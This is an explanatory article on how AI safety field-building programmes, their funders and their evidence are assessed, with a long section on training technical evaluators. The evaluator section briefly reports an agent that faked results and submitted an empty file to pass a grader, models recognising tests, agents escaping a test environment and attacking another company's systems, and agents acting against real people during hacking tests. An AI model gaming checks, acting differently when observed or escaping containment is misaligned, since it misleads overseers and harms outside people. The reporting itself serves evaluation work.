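# How AI safety field-building programmes are justified and assessed

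## What AI safety field-building programmes do and who pays for them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some people in the field research how AI systems behave and how to control them, while others work on law, policy and standards. Field-building supports this work by enlarging or strengthening the field's people and organisations. A field-building programme may teach a course, pay a stipend, publish vacancies or help a young organisation find its first finance director. Its effect on safety depends on what the people and organisations it helps go on to do.

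Near-term harms are those that AI systems already cause or will soon cause, such as discrimination, fraud, unsafe advice and loss of privacy. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale. The largest funder of field-building, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), has organised this part of its giving around catastrophic risk. Its fund description, *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, says such a risk could do severe or even irreversible harm to people on a global scale.

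### One career and four kinds of programme

The programmes form a talent pipeline, a sequence of courses, fellowships and introductions that takes people from first interest to a job in the field. Nadia, a hypothetical software engineer who has read about AI risk, signs up for an introductory online course with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that started in 2022. The course persuades her to change careers but does not qualify her for a research post, so she applies to several fellowships and wins a place on one that pairs her with an experienced researcher for three months.

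Some field-building courses and fellowships train people to do AI safety research. The best-known fellowship is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), and the largest is SPAR, which matches part-time mentees with mentors. AI Safety Camp, LASR Labs, Astra and ERA offer similar training that varies in length and level.

Nadia's project is to build a test of whether a model follows its instructions when nobody seems to be watching. The fellowship is also preparing her to be a technical evaluator, someone who designs and runs tests of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Evaluator training can have its own curriculum, as in the evaluations part of the ARENA engineering bootcamp, or be part of a general fellowship. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) lists an Oxford mathematics undergraduate who is working on tests for misaligned behaviour with two staff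 members of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that examines advanced models.

One of those two staff members, Alex Souly, took a similar route to Nadia's. Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft, took a BlueDot course, and left the job with a grant that paid for a master's degree in machine learning. After an internship in Berkeley, Souly joined the Institute to build evaluations. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* includes Souly among its four profiles of past recipients. A funder picks such profiles because they turned out well, so they show that the route is possible but not how many people complete it.

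After the fellowship, Nadia needs to find an employer. Job boards and referral services are meant to shorten that search. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, runs the main job board. Kairos, which runs several field-building programmes, is piloting Talent Commons, a database in which programmes share information about promising people they have taught or interviewed, if those people consent.

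The job that would suit her does not exist yet. A small testing organisation can afford three more evaluators, but its founder spends the week on payroll, visas and contracts and has no time to run a hiring round. A fourth kind of programme helps organisations hire operations staff and managers. Through one of these the founder meets an operations manager, and two months later the vacancy is on the job board and Nadia gets it. Żurek (2026) writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that an unfilled post such as head of operations can stop an organisation from growing, and that filling it can make room for several researchers. Her evidence is unpublished data and five interviews with senior operations staff, so it shows that practitioners report this bottleneck but not how common it is. Programmes that help with this kind of hiring include the Generator Residency, which Kairos runs with the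 research centre Constellation, and a track for founders and field-builders at MATS. Successif and High Impact Professionals advise people who already have long careers elsewhere.

### Inputs, outcomes and what would have happened anyway

Evaluators of programmes separate inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are the money, staff time and mentors' hours that a programme uses. Outputs are what it directly delivers, such as fellows taught or vacancies listed. Outcomes are the changes that follow, first in people's careers and much later, if all goes well, in the safety of AI systems. The outcome programmes usually report is a placement, meaning that someone who used the programme took a job or fellowship in the field.

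Four programmes helped Nadia get her job, and each could truthfully count her as a placement. Adding up their reports would therefore count one new evaluator four times.

Counting her once would still not settle what the programmes achieved. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Nadia was reading about AI risk before she took any course. Suppose she had a 60% chance of reaching a similar job without the fellowship; then the fellowship deserves credit for 0.4 of a placement. Replacement is the possibility that an equally good person would have filled the role if the placed person had not. If the employer had an even chance of finding such a person, the field gained about 0.2 of a worker:

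(1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

The numbers are made up and the calculation is crude. A candidate Nadia beat to the job may do equally useful safety work elsewhere, in which case the field gained more than 0.2. A fellowship that only brings her into the field a year sooner still adds a year of work.

### How the field grew, and how large it is

80,000 Hours, the oldest of these organisations, began in Oxford in 2011 to advise people who wanted careers with large social benefits, and later made AI a leading priority. AI Safety Camp started in 2018. MATS grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative in 2021 and 2022. According to a grant record copied in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*, Open Philanthropy supported MATS from April 2022 and then paid for its third cohort.

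These programmes have grown rapidly since then. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026, and she found that many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Another 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for policy and governance work. Kairos (2026), which now runs SPAR, reports that the latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to take well over 500 mentees. Many of the additional applications are weaker, but Kairos also sees more strong ones than before.

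It is harder to say how many people already work in the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) gives the best recent estimate, about 1,100 full-time equivalents, of whom 600 do technical work and 500 do policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. An earlier estimate by the same author gave 400 for 2022. Hilton's count for 80,000 Hours, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), also came to about 400.

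The author listed every known organisation and used staff pages, LinkedIn entries and publications to make what the author calls an intuitive guess at how many people worked full-time on safety at each. Readers found several entries too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 rather than the listed 30, and a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley counted 18 technical staff there rather than 10. The list also has little coverage of Chinese groups. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the count might need to rise by 50 to 100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people for the technical half.

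The same problem makes the growth rate uncertain. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years implies growth of about 40% a year, but some of the increase comes from organisations the earlier list had missed. The curves the author fitted to the data since 2010 give 21% a year for technical staff and roughly 30% for the rest. These rates may be too low, because the model assigns every organisation its present headcount from the day it opened, which inflates the figures for the early years.

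The headcount also depends on where the field's boundary is drawn. The technical list includes MATS and Constellation, which mostly support other people's research, but neither list includes 80,000 Hours or BlueDot. The policy list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, much of whose work concerns near-term harms. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives a looser figure of "only a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI. Probably between one thousand and a few thousand people worked in the field in late 2025. In spring 2026, Żurek looked for a reliable headcount for that year and did not find one.

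Two thousand or more fellowship graduates in a single year is a large number compared with any figure in that range. But some of them will have completed two fellowships, and others will return to university or their old jobs. There is a separate dispute about whether the field is short of people and, if so, which people it lacks.

### Who pays

Philanthropists pay for most AI safety field-building, and Coefficient Giving pays far more than the others. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who still supply most of its money. It took its present name in 2025 to reflect its growing number of donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, across all causes.

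Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a platform for funding small projects, compares the main funders as of 1 November 2026. The figures cover all of AI safety, including research.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
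| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32M | about $138M |

On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and will supply about 54% of the 2026 total. Both shares are approximate, because money that one funder passes to another is sometimes counted twice and several entries are Manifund's guesses. The $409 million also includes all of two Coefficient funds, one of which also supports work on biological risks and the effective altruism movement. Żurek, working separately, thought Coefficient probably supplied well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety.

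How much of this goes to field-building is not public. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) combines funding for technical safety, security and field-building into one yearly total, which was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 and is expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The closest thing to a separate figure is the total for the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund, which made 43 grants worth $85 million in 2025 and pays for fellowships, community support and career changes.

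A capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving handles this work. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by one of its members, describes the team's remit as increasing the amount of talent that aims to prevent global catastrophes, now mostly from AI. The team takes applications through open calls. One, *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, invites proposals for fellowships, courses, workshops and conferences, and another covers projects specific to AI. A third scheme, which paid individuals like Souly to retrain, moved to BlueDot in September 2026. BlueDot, itself a Coefficient grantee with $25.6 million over three years from 2025, now both trains newcomers and decides which of them receive money to change careers. By 1 November it had made 95 career-transition grants, averaging about $59,000.

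Reliance on one donor disadvantages programmes that do not suit it. Żurek points out that constraints on Coefficient's public position rule out whole groups of projects, whose founders then have few other funders to approach.

In 2026 Kairos announced a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient, which it described as one of the largest commitments Coefficient had made to AI safety field-building. Kairos opened in mid-2024 and had three employees in January 2026. It had 12 when it announced the grant and wanted 18 by the end of the year. Besides SPAR, the Generator Residency and Talent Commons, it runs Pathfinder, which funds and mentors the organisers of university AI safety groups, and a series of short workshops for people about to change careers. The grant also pays for an incubator for new organisations, due to open in early 2027, and a team for short-lived projects. One reader of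 the announcement worried that Kairos was taking on too many things at once and overestimating how clear success would look in each new area.

At $25 million a year, this is about three times the annual value of BlueDot's grant. It is about twice the annual value of MATS's grant, if MATS received $23.6 million over two years in May 2025. Those details come from a record copied in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*, an entry the site flags as having failed a source check.

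In 2026, people discussing talent programmes estimated that at least $70 million had gone into them so far. That figure is best read as a loose lower bound, since the Kairos and BlueDot grants alone come to $75.6 million. It is reasonable to leave out the Kairos grant, which was promised over two years and is mostly unspent, but BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that BlueDot by itself had raised $71 million. The amount committed to such programmes by late 2026 was certainly well above $100 million.

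## The case for spending on people, and whether people are scarce

The argument for spending money on field-building has several premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. More capable people working on AI safety would reduce the risk from AI.
2. Such people are scarce, so organisations would do more or better work if they could hire more of them.
3. Field-building programmes add people who would not otherwise have come.
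4. These people become useful while their work can still make a difference.
5. The gain exceeds what the same money would achieve if it paid for research or policy work directly.

Showing that programmes add people to the field requires comparing participants with similar people who did not attend. The other premises depend largely on what employers, trainers and funders report, and on how much time is left.

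### Multiplication and robustness

Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, gives the usual argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Someone who could spend a career on safety research might first spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do the same. If the friend agrees, the field gets almost two careers instead of one. Bergal calls this version naive because it depends on how good the persuader's own work would have been and on how readily talented people change their plans.

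80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) estimates how many careers BlueDot's courses have produced. It reports that the courses have reached 7,000 or more people, of whom almost 1,000 now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses deserve a tenth of the credit for each of those careers, a team of seven has produced the equivalent of almost 100, or about 14 per member of staff. 80,000 Hours assumed a tenth because it looks modest. The 1,000 probably includes jobs that other counts leave out, because the best count of the whole field in late 2025 was about 1,100 people. That explanation is much more likely than nearly everyone in AI safety having taken a BlueDot course. A stricter definition of AI safety work might halve the 100 careers, which would still be a very good return for seven people and some outside course facilitators.

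Field-building also appeals to funders who do not know which research to pay for. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that specialists disagreed on basic questions such as how AI was most likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and perhaps agreed less than they had a few years earlier. If a research agenda turns out to be mistaken, a grant for it is mostly wasted, but a trained person can switch to a better agenda. Spending on people should therefore keep its value in more possible futures.

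That argument assumes that people stay flexible. A fellowship usually places them with a mentor who already has an agenda, and many go on to work on it. If thousands of fellows learn the same few approaches, the field grows without becoming more robust. MATS acknowledged in 2023 that its scholars might defer too much to their mentors. It required each scholar to write a research plan that named the threat they were addressing and explained how the project would help, and it reported that several had changed mentors. Even if people do stay flexible, it is uncertain whether a bigger field makes AI safer at all.

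Third, money may soon be easier to find than people. One reader of Bergal's essay expected donors from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to bring in so much new funding that the field would mainly lack good people and projects to spend it on. Even without those donors, the main funders expected to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If funding grows faster than the number of people who can use it well, each additional capable person becomes more valuable.

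### Which people are scarce

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the conversations were about technical work, and fewer were about governance. Teichman presents his findings as a synthesis of impressions and does not say how many interviewees held each view.

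Interviewees described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a few newcomers before the guidance gets worse. An organisation whose seniors have no time left cannot train anybody, even if it has money for salaries, so it hires only people who can work almost unsupervised from the start. It also becomes very afraid of hiring mistakes, since a weak hire needs supervision it cannot spare. Employers most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, followed by a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. Degrees, interviews and even publications count for less. Fellowships matter to employers partly because a mentor watches the candidate work for months.

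The field's absorption capacity is the number of new people that existing organisations can supervise, manage and pay. Suppose that 150 of the roughly 600 technical staff counted in 2025 can supervise, and that each can take on two newcomers a year, making 300 places. Only 300 graduates then get jobs, whether the fellowships produce 600 or 2,000. An extra graduate gives employers a little more choice, while an extra supervisor adds one experienced researcher and two places for newcomers. Apart from the staff count, these figures are invented, but they illustrate how a field can be short of people and still gain little from training more of them.

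When many people apply for entry-level jobs, an employer is also more likely to find an equally good replacement for any one of them. Nadia's fellowship got credit for 0.2 of a worker on the assumption that her employer had a 50% chance of finding someone equally good. If the chance were 90%, the credit would fall to 0.04.

Żurek's 2026 review is consistent with this. She found a shortage of senior researchers alongside the 2,000 or more fellowship graduates and the acceptance rates below 3%. Research managers, who help other people plan and finish projects, seemed particularly hard to find. The low acceptance rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because people apply to several fellowships at once and many applicants are unsuitable. Stronger evidence is that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, apparently because their staff doubt that the next applicant is worth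 a place that already exists. The staff may often be wrong, since Żurek points out that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well.

Her review is not independent confirmation, however, because she relied heavily on material from MATS, including Teichman's interviews, as she acknowledges. MATS also has an interest in the matter, because it runs a fellowship and was asking for donations when it published. But an organisation that trains juniors gains little by reporting that employers cannot absorb them, so that finding is easier to believe.

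Another set of interviews suggests that employers cause some of the scarcity. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 conversations, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. One organisation received 670 applications for a special-projects post, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 applicants per round who looked qualified to advance. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and one candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Several candidates thought that organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire.

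Most of these candidates came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, and people who have trouble getting hired tend to blame the hiring process. Some evidence also supports the employers. At one organisation, applicants with impressive operational careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. 80,000 Hours gives a similar explanation for why posts stay unfilled when hundreds of people apply. Only a few applicants have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. The second-best candidate may then be much worse than the best.

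Scarcity also varies by specialism. Żurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI-company vacancies on the 80,000 Hours board asked for information-security skills, for which there are very few training programmes. In governance, the people MATS Research interviewed wanted candidates who knew from experience how agencies and legislatures work, but found that many technically strong applicants did not. Organisations are also short of generalists. Some large organisations had people free to supervise newcomers, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

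The evidence therefore supports a narrower premise than field-builders usually state. There is a shortage of people who can lead, supervise or work alone, but not of people who have finished a course or a first fellowship. A programme can still do a lot of good by raising someone to the standard employers want, or by producing people who create jobs for others. MATS made the second point in 2023, when critics said there were too few jobs for its graduates. Three alumni had already started teams or organisations that could hire, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

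### How soon people become useful

When Kairos started in 2024, it estimated that its best participants would take one to three years to have an impact, which was slow enough that it considered moving away from early-career people altogether. It now estimates five to nine months, and has expanded its support for university groups as a result. Kairos attributes most of the change to urgency, since more people now drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to enter the field immediately.

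The new estimate applies to a select group, roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of those in Pathfinder. It comes from staff who noticed many such people "converting unusually fast", which mostly meant moving into safety work. A student who takes a safety job in month six may not yet have done anything useful in it. Staff may also have considered some participants promising partly because they moved quickly. The ordinary SPAR mentee surely takes longer, and some never move into safety work. Still, other observers see the same trend. Bergal reports that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved, and concedes that short timelines weaken the case for programmes aimed at schoolchildren.

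Even nine months may be a long time. One reader of Bergal's essay expected AI to outperform top human experts at nearly everything by 2028, and guessed that half the people who start on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI, because its research ability would grow faster than theirs. This reader would already be cutting back introductory programmes. Forecasts of 2028 were fairly ordinary by late 2026, although some forecasters expect it to take much longer.

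If AI overtakes human researchers in mid-2028, someone who enters a programme in January 2027 and takes five to nine months to become useful, as Kairos now estimates, would have nine to thirteen months to contribute. Under Kairos's old estimate, the same person would have had six months at best, and more likely none. A doctorate begun in 2027 would end too late to matter. On these assumptions there is still a case for training new researchers, but it depends on Kairos's current estimate, which is too optimistic for most participants.

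Another reader answered that very little of the field's impact comes from research. In this reader's view, most alignment work is useless, as is most work in any field, and people in AI safety do good chiefly by helping others understand the situation or by building tools that help governments and companies coordinate. This reader added that newcomers use AI models to make up for missing experience. The first reader accepted the point about policy and communication but thought that people who cannot contribute to research would struggle to find mentors. The first reader also thought that an AI agent might soon direct a team of agents as well as a newcomer could, unless the newcomer had some real knowledge of the field.

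The value of training depends heavily on what it teaches. Some teams at AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" within three years, and that AI agents now wrote whole features on their own. Senior engineers got far more out of these agents than juniors did because they could recognise badly designed code and send it back. Juniors tended to accept it and leave software that someone later had to rewrite, so automation was raising the standard a new person had to meet.

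Employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They expected to place more value on strategic judgement, working with other people, directing AI systems, and "research taste", which means picking a promising question, keeping the project to a sensible size and dropping what isn't working. MATS divides researchers into iterators, who run experiments on an established agenda, and connectors, who create new agendas. Technical employers mostly wanted iterators in late 2025, but a majority of those interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years.

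Fellows spend three months on a mentor's project, which is good practice at iterating, but employers expect AI to take over that part of research. Several employers also found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

It is hard to say how far to trust these predictions. When a reader asked MATS Research how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up, it replied that it had not formally checked but thought the report's predictions were "directionally correct". The interviews also took place before a year of very fast progress, and a timeline of two to five years now looks slow.

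Short timelines may instead favour experienced recruits. Several participants quoted in *AI safety is maturing* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field for most generalist jobs within weeks, while the judgement and contacts that senior jobs require take years or decades to build. If so, recruiting an experienced manager is faster than training one. A reader who runs a careers bootcamp for such professionals found the claim surprising and said it would be good news if true.

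### Whether trained people speed up AI development

Some graduates of safety programmes go on to do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Critics have long worried that field-building therefore speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

The usual reply is that safety is the smaller field, so each person matters more there. One reader of Bergal's essay illustrated this with made-up numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that sent 500 people to each side would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of its graduates went into capabilities. The real split is much better than half, at least at MATS, where a commenter from the programme says career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities.

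MATS argued in 2023 that one more median scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, because many capabilities researchers worked on irrelevant topics such as image generation and because safety had more easy problems left. The MATS commenter now thinks the figure is nearer 100, but allows that 10 "isn't crazy". Neither estimate is based on data, and the gap between them shows how uncertain the ratio is. MATS's stronger argument is that its median scholar was already a graduate student in a technical subject and would probably have worked in AI anyway, so an alumnus in a capabilities job may well have ended up there without the programme.

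A reader of Kairos's 2026 announcement raised a version of the objection that these replies do not answer. The reader supposed that AI progress at its present speed requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and that plenty of people want the capabilities jobs because they pay so well. The reader then asked whether a programme that trains equal numbers of both would speed up AI progress or slow it down.

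If there are 9,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 100 of each, the ratio falls from 9 to 1 to about 8.3 to 1. The usual reasoning counts this as an improvement. The questioner, however, assumes that companies were short of safety staff. With 1,100 safety researchers, they can employ 9,900 capabilities researchers at the original ratio, and they fill the remaining places with other people who want the salary. Development then goes about 10% faster, and it would speed up even if every graduate had gone into safety. The first calculation assumes that safety work restrains AI companies, while the second assumes that it allows them to proceed.

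The organiser of a university safety group replied that safety is the more neglected field, that Kairos screens applicants for their motives, and that it also supports policy and political work. The questioner felt this missed the point and wanted a serious effort to help people leave jobs where they were making things worse.

A fixed ratio of nine to one is not believable. 80,000 Hours observes that the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field in staff and money, which would be unlikely if companies had to wait for safety researchers. A weaker version of the objection holds up. Another of Bergal's readers argued that methods for making today's models behave well let companies deploy those models sooner, though the same methods may fail on much more capable systems. Career statistics cannot show this effect, because the people who cause it count as safety researchers. The effect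 should be larger for work that makes a commercial model more reliable than for testing models for dangerous abilities or drafting regulation, so the objection applies more to some programmes than others.

The broadest objection to field-building came from a reader who wrote that earlier efforts to interest people in catastrophic risk led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those count, field-building has probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk, without which the world would be facing the same technology with less awareness of its dangers. Neither claim about the past can be tested. Bergal also replied that AI now attracts so much money and talent from elsewhere that a few more people make little difference to how fast it advances,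 and this point matters more to a funder deciding today.

### Recruiting instead of doing the work

According to the multiplication argument, recruiting two researchers does more good than being one. By the same reasoning, recruiting two recruiters ought to be better still, and if everyone in the field followed it, nobody would be left to do the work. Some other consideration therefore has to limit how many people move into field-building. Leading field-builders do want more people to make that move. 80,000 Hours quotes with approval Bergal's view that many recent hires at the larger technical and policy organisations could do more good by founding or joining organisations that build the field. Both are talking about the next few people to move, and nobody proposes that everyone should.

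The return on field-building depends on how much time is left. Suppose a field-builder brings in *r* people a year who would not otherwise have come, that each needs *d* years to become useful, and that human work will matter for another *T* years. Together the recruits will contribute *r*(*T* − *d*)²/2 years of work, compared with *T* years if the field-builder had done the work personally. If the recruits are themselves field-builders, the delay occurs twice and the total becomes *r*²(*T* − 2*d*)³/6. The table sets *r* at 2, a little below the rate of about three a year per staff member implied by 80,000 Hours' figures for BlueDot. The table's shorter delay is the midpoint of Kairos's new range, and its longer delay is the midpoint of the old range.

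| Years left | Delay before a recruit is useful | Doing the work | Recruiting researchers | Recruiting field-builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 2 years of work | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 years | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 months | 5 | 19.5 | 37.6 |
| 5 | 2 years | 5 | 9.0 | 0.7 |

Even recruiting recruiters is worthwhile with five years left and quick recruits. With two years left, recruiting researchers only breaks even and recruiting recruiters is a waste. The calculation overstates the value of field-building because it assumes that every recruit is as good as the recruiter and finds a job with a supervisor. Someone also has to pay the recruits' salaries.

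The evidence that money does more good in field-building than in direct grants is mostly the judgement of people who make such grants. Bergal joined Coefficient in 2021 and at first split the week between technical safety grants and capacity-building grants, then moved entirely to capacity-building because it seemed several times more valuable, perhaps ten times. Bergal thinks technical grants have improved considerably since then. Few people have seen both kinds of grant so closely, but this is still one grantmaker's opinion of their own team. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025, a little of it for risks other than AI. That figure is a better guide to Coefficient's spending on field-building than the $85 million paid out by its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund.

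Recruits also leave other work. One reader of Bergal's essay had met dozens of people who felt pressured to work on AI whatever their background, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. Another replied that two doctors from public health now do exceptional work on AI risk. These two examples do not show how much public health lost when the doctors left, and the multiplication argument does not count such losses.

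Senior people face the least conflict between recruiting others and doing the work themselves. 80,000 Hours notes that an academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students. Supervision is the field's greatest shortage, so a senior researcher who gives up research and mentoring to run a recruitment programme removes some of the supervised places its graduates will need.

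## Training technical evaluators

Nadia's fellowship project was to test whether a model follows its instructions when nobody seems to be watching. People in the field call this kind of test an evaluation, or eval. Building a good one draws on software engineering, experimental design, statistics and some knowledge of how AI could cause harm. Few newcomers have all of these skills, which is the usual argument for giving evaluators their own specialised training.

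### What an evaluator does

Evaluators start by choosing a question. Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union belong to a network that compares testing methods. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they build anything. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out which decision a result will inform, who will make that decision, and what result would change it. If a company would release its model whatever an evaluator found, the test would not be worth much effort. Choosing a question requires knowing how harm occurs and how companies and regulators make decisions. Evaluators who test for near-term harms, such as unsafe medical advice from a chatbot, start the same way.

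Nadia then has to design the test, and most of the problems this raises would be familiar to an experimental psychologist. She might write pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether a supervisor will read the model's output. If the model disobeys more often in the unsupervised version, the missing supervisor is the likely cause. She also needs a baseline, because a model sometimes breaks an instruction because it didn't understand it. And she has to consider whether the model recognises both versions as a test, since neither would then show how it behaves unobserved. *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Orallo, Romero, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly recognise tests, and that Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings.

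Scoring rules can also be flawed. The same digest describes benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that gave AI agents credit for clicking a "Save" button but did not check whether the database had changed. Another benchmark's grader checked only that an agent's reported results looked valid. One agent invented the results and submitted an empty file instead of the model it was supposed to train.

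Running the test is mostly software engineering, and it includes elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. An evaluator may rewrite the prompt, supply better tools or allow more attempts. An evaluator who does this badly will report that a model cannot do something when it can. Elicitation is suited to finding out the worst a model could do, but ordinary use should be tested under ordinary conditions. To compare two models, the evaluator must also give both the same settings and score them by the same criteria. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the network's guidance for independent evaluators, which covers these points as well as keeping logs and debugging. Evaluators of agents increasingly need security skills too. The UK institute paused its riskiest hacking tests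 after agents acted against real people during one of them, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Last, the evaluator has to report how uncertain the result is. Suppose the model breaks its instructions in 4 of 100 supervised runs and 9 of 100 unsupervised ones. The difference is 5 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 100 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 100) ≈ 0.035

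The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −2 to 12 points, so there may be no difference. With 1,000 runs of each kind and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 3 and 7 points, but only if the runs are independent. If Nadia ran 20 scenarios 50 times each, runs of the same scenario would tend to give similar results, and the true uncertainty would be larger. She then has to explain this to an official who doesn't know what a standard error is, and decide whether to withhold any details that would help someone misuse the model.

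A model's results can depend heavily on the choice of test. Orallo and colleagues describe an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI, the US government's testing body. The model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek itself had published, but did worse on a private set of tasks that CAISI had committed to beforehand. CAISI judged it to be about eight months behind the best American models.

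### Who employs evaluators

AI companies test their own models, and independent groups such as Apollo Research and METR also test them. Governments have become large employers of evaluators too. The UK's AI Security Institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and depends on their goodwill.

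Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate those models and request access to them. Companies that do not comply risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials can read a company's answers without running tests, so these requests create less work for evaluators than the power to evaluate models eventually could. The law also generally exempts testing that companies do before releasing a model, which narrows what the Office can pursue.

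Compulsory outside testing would raise demand for evaluators further. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the UK House of Commons, wrote to the minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still enough or whether the government is considering legal requirements. If Britain made testing compulsory, its institute or licensed private testers would have to examine every model the law covered, including those from companies that now decline testing. But a question from a committee chair is far from becoming law, and a programme that trains people for jobs that depend on a future law exposes them to the risk that those jobs will never exist.

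### Whether evaluators are scarce

One justification given for the International Programme on AI Evaluation, a course based in Valencia, is that government institutes and leading laboratories worldwide lack experts in evaluation. The programme's website, *AI evaluation programme*, makes this claim without giving vacancy figures. Most of the available staffing numbers come from Brussels and London.

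The Brussels team is small for its task. Stan put the unit that enforces the rules on advanced models at 36 people. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Commission told the European Parliament its AI safety unit had over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff, and that most had technical backgrounds. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

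McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that 38 more people would join the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts over 2027, provided the budget allows. The two figures may well cover largely the same jobs, and some of those jobs will go to people who do no testing. The Commission can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, some of them technical auditors, which it appointed in June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

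A government's team may be small because the government lacks money or hires slowly, even when suitable people exist. Transformer's account from autumn 2025 suggests that these were much of the problem in Brussels. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, far below what AI companies pay. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and there was political pressure to balance nationalities. However, one researcher quoted in the article said that the pool of European experts was very small and that many of the best had left for the United States or for cities such as London and Paris.

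The UK institute, set up a year before the AI Office, hired much faster, and at least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025. Its salaries are also below those of private companies, but it pays more than the normal civil-service rate and opens many technical roles to nearly all nationalities. Both employers were recruiting from the same profession in the same years, so the terms of employment probably explain much of the difference. A course can widen the pool from which the AI Office hires only if its graduates are EU citizens who want to live in Brussels on the office's salaries.

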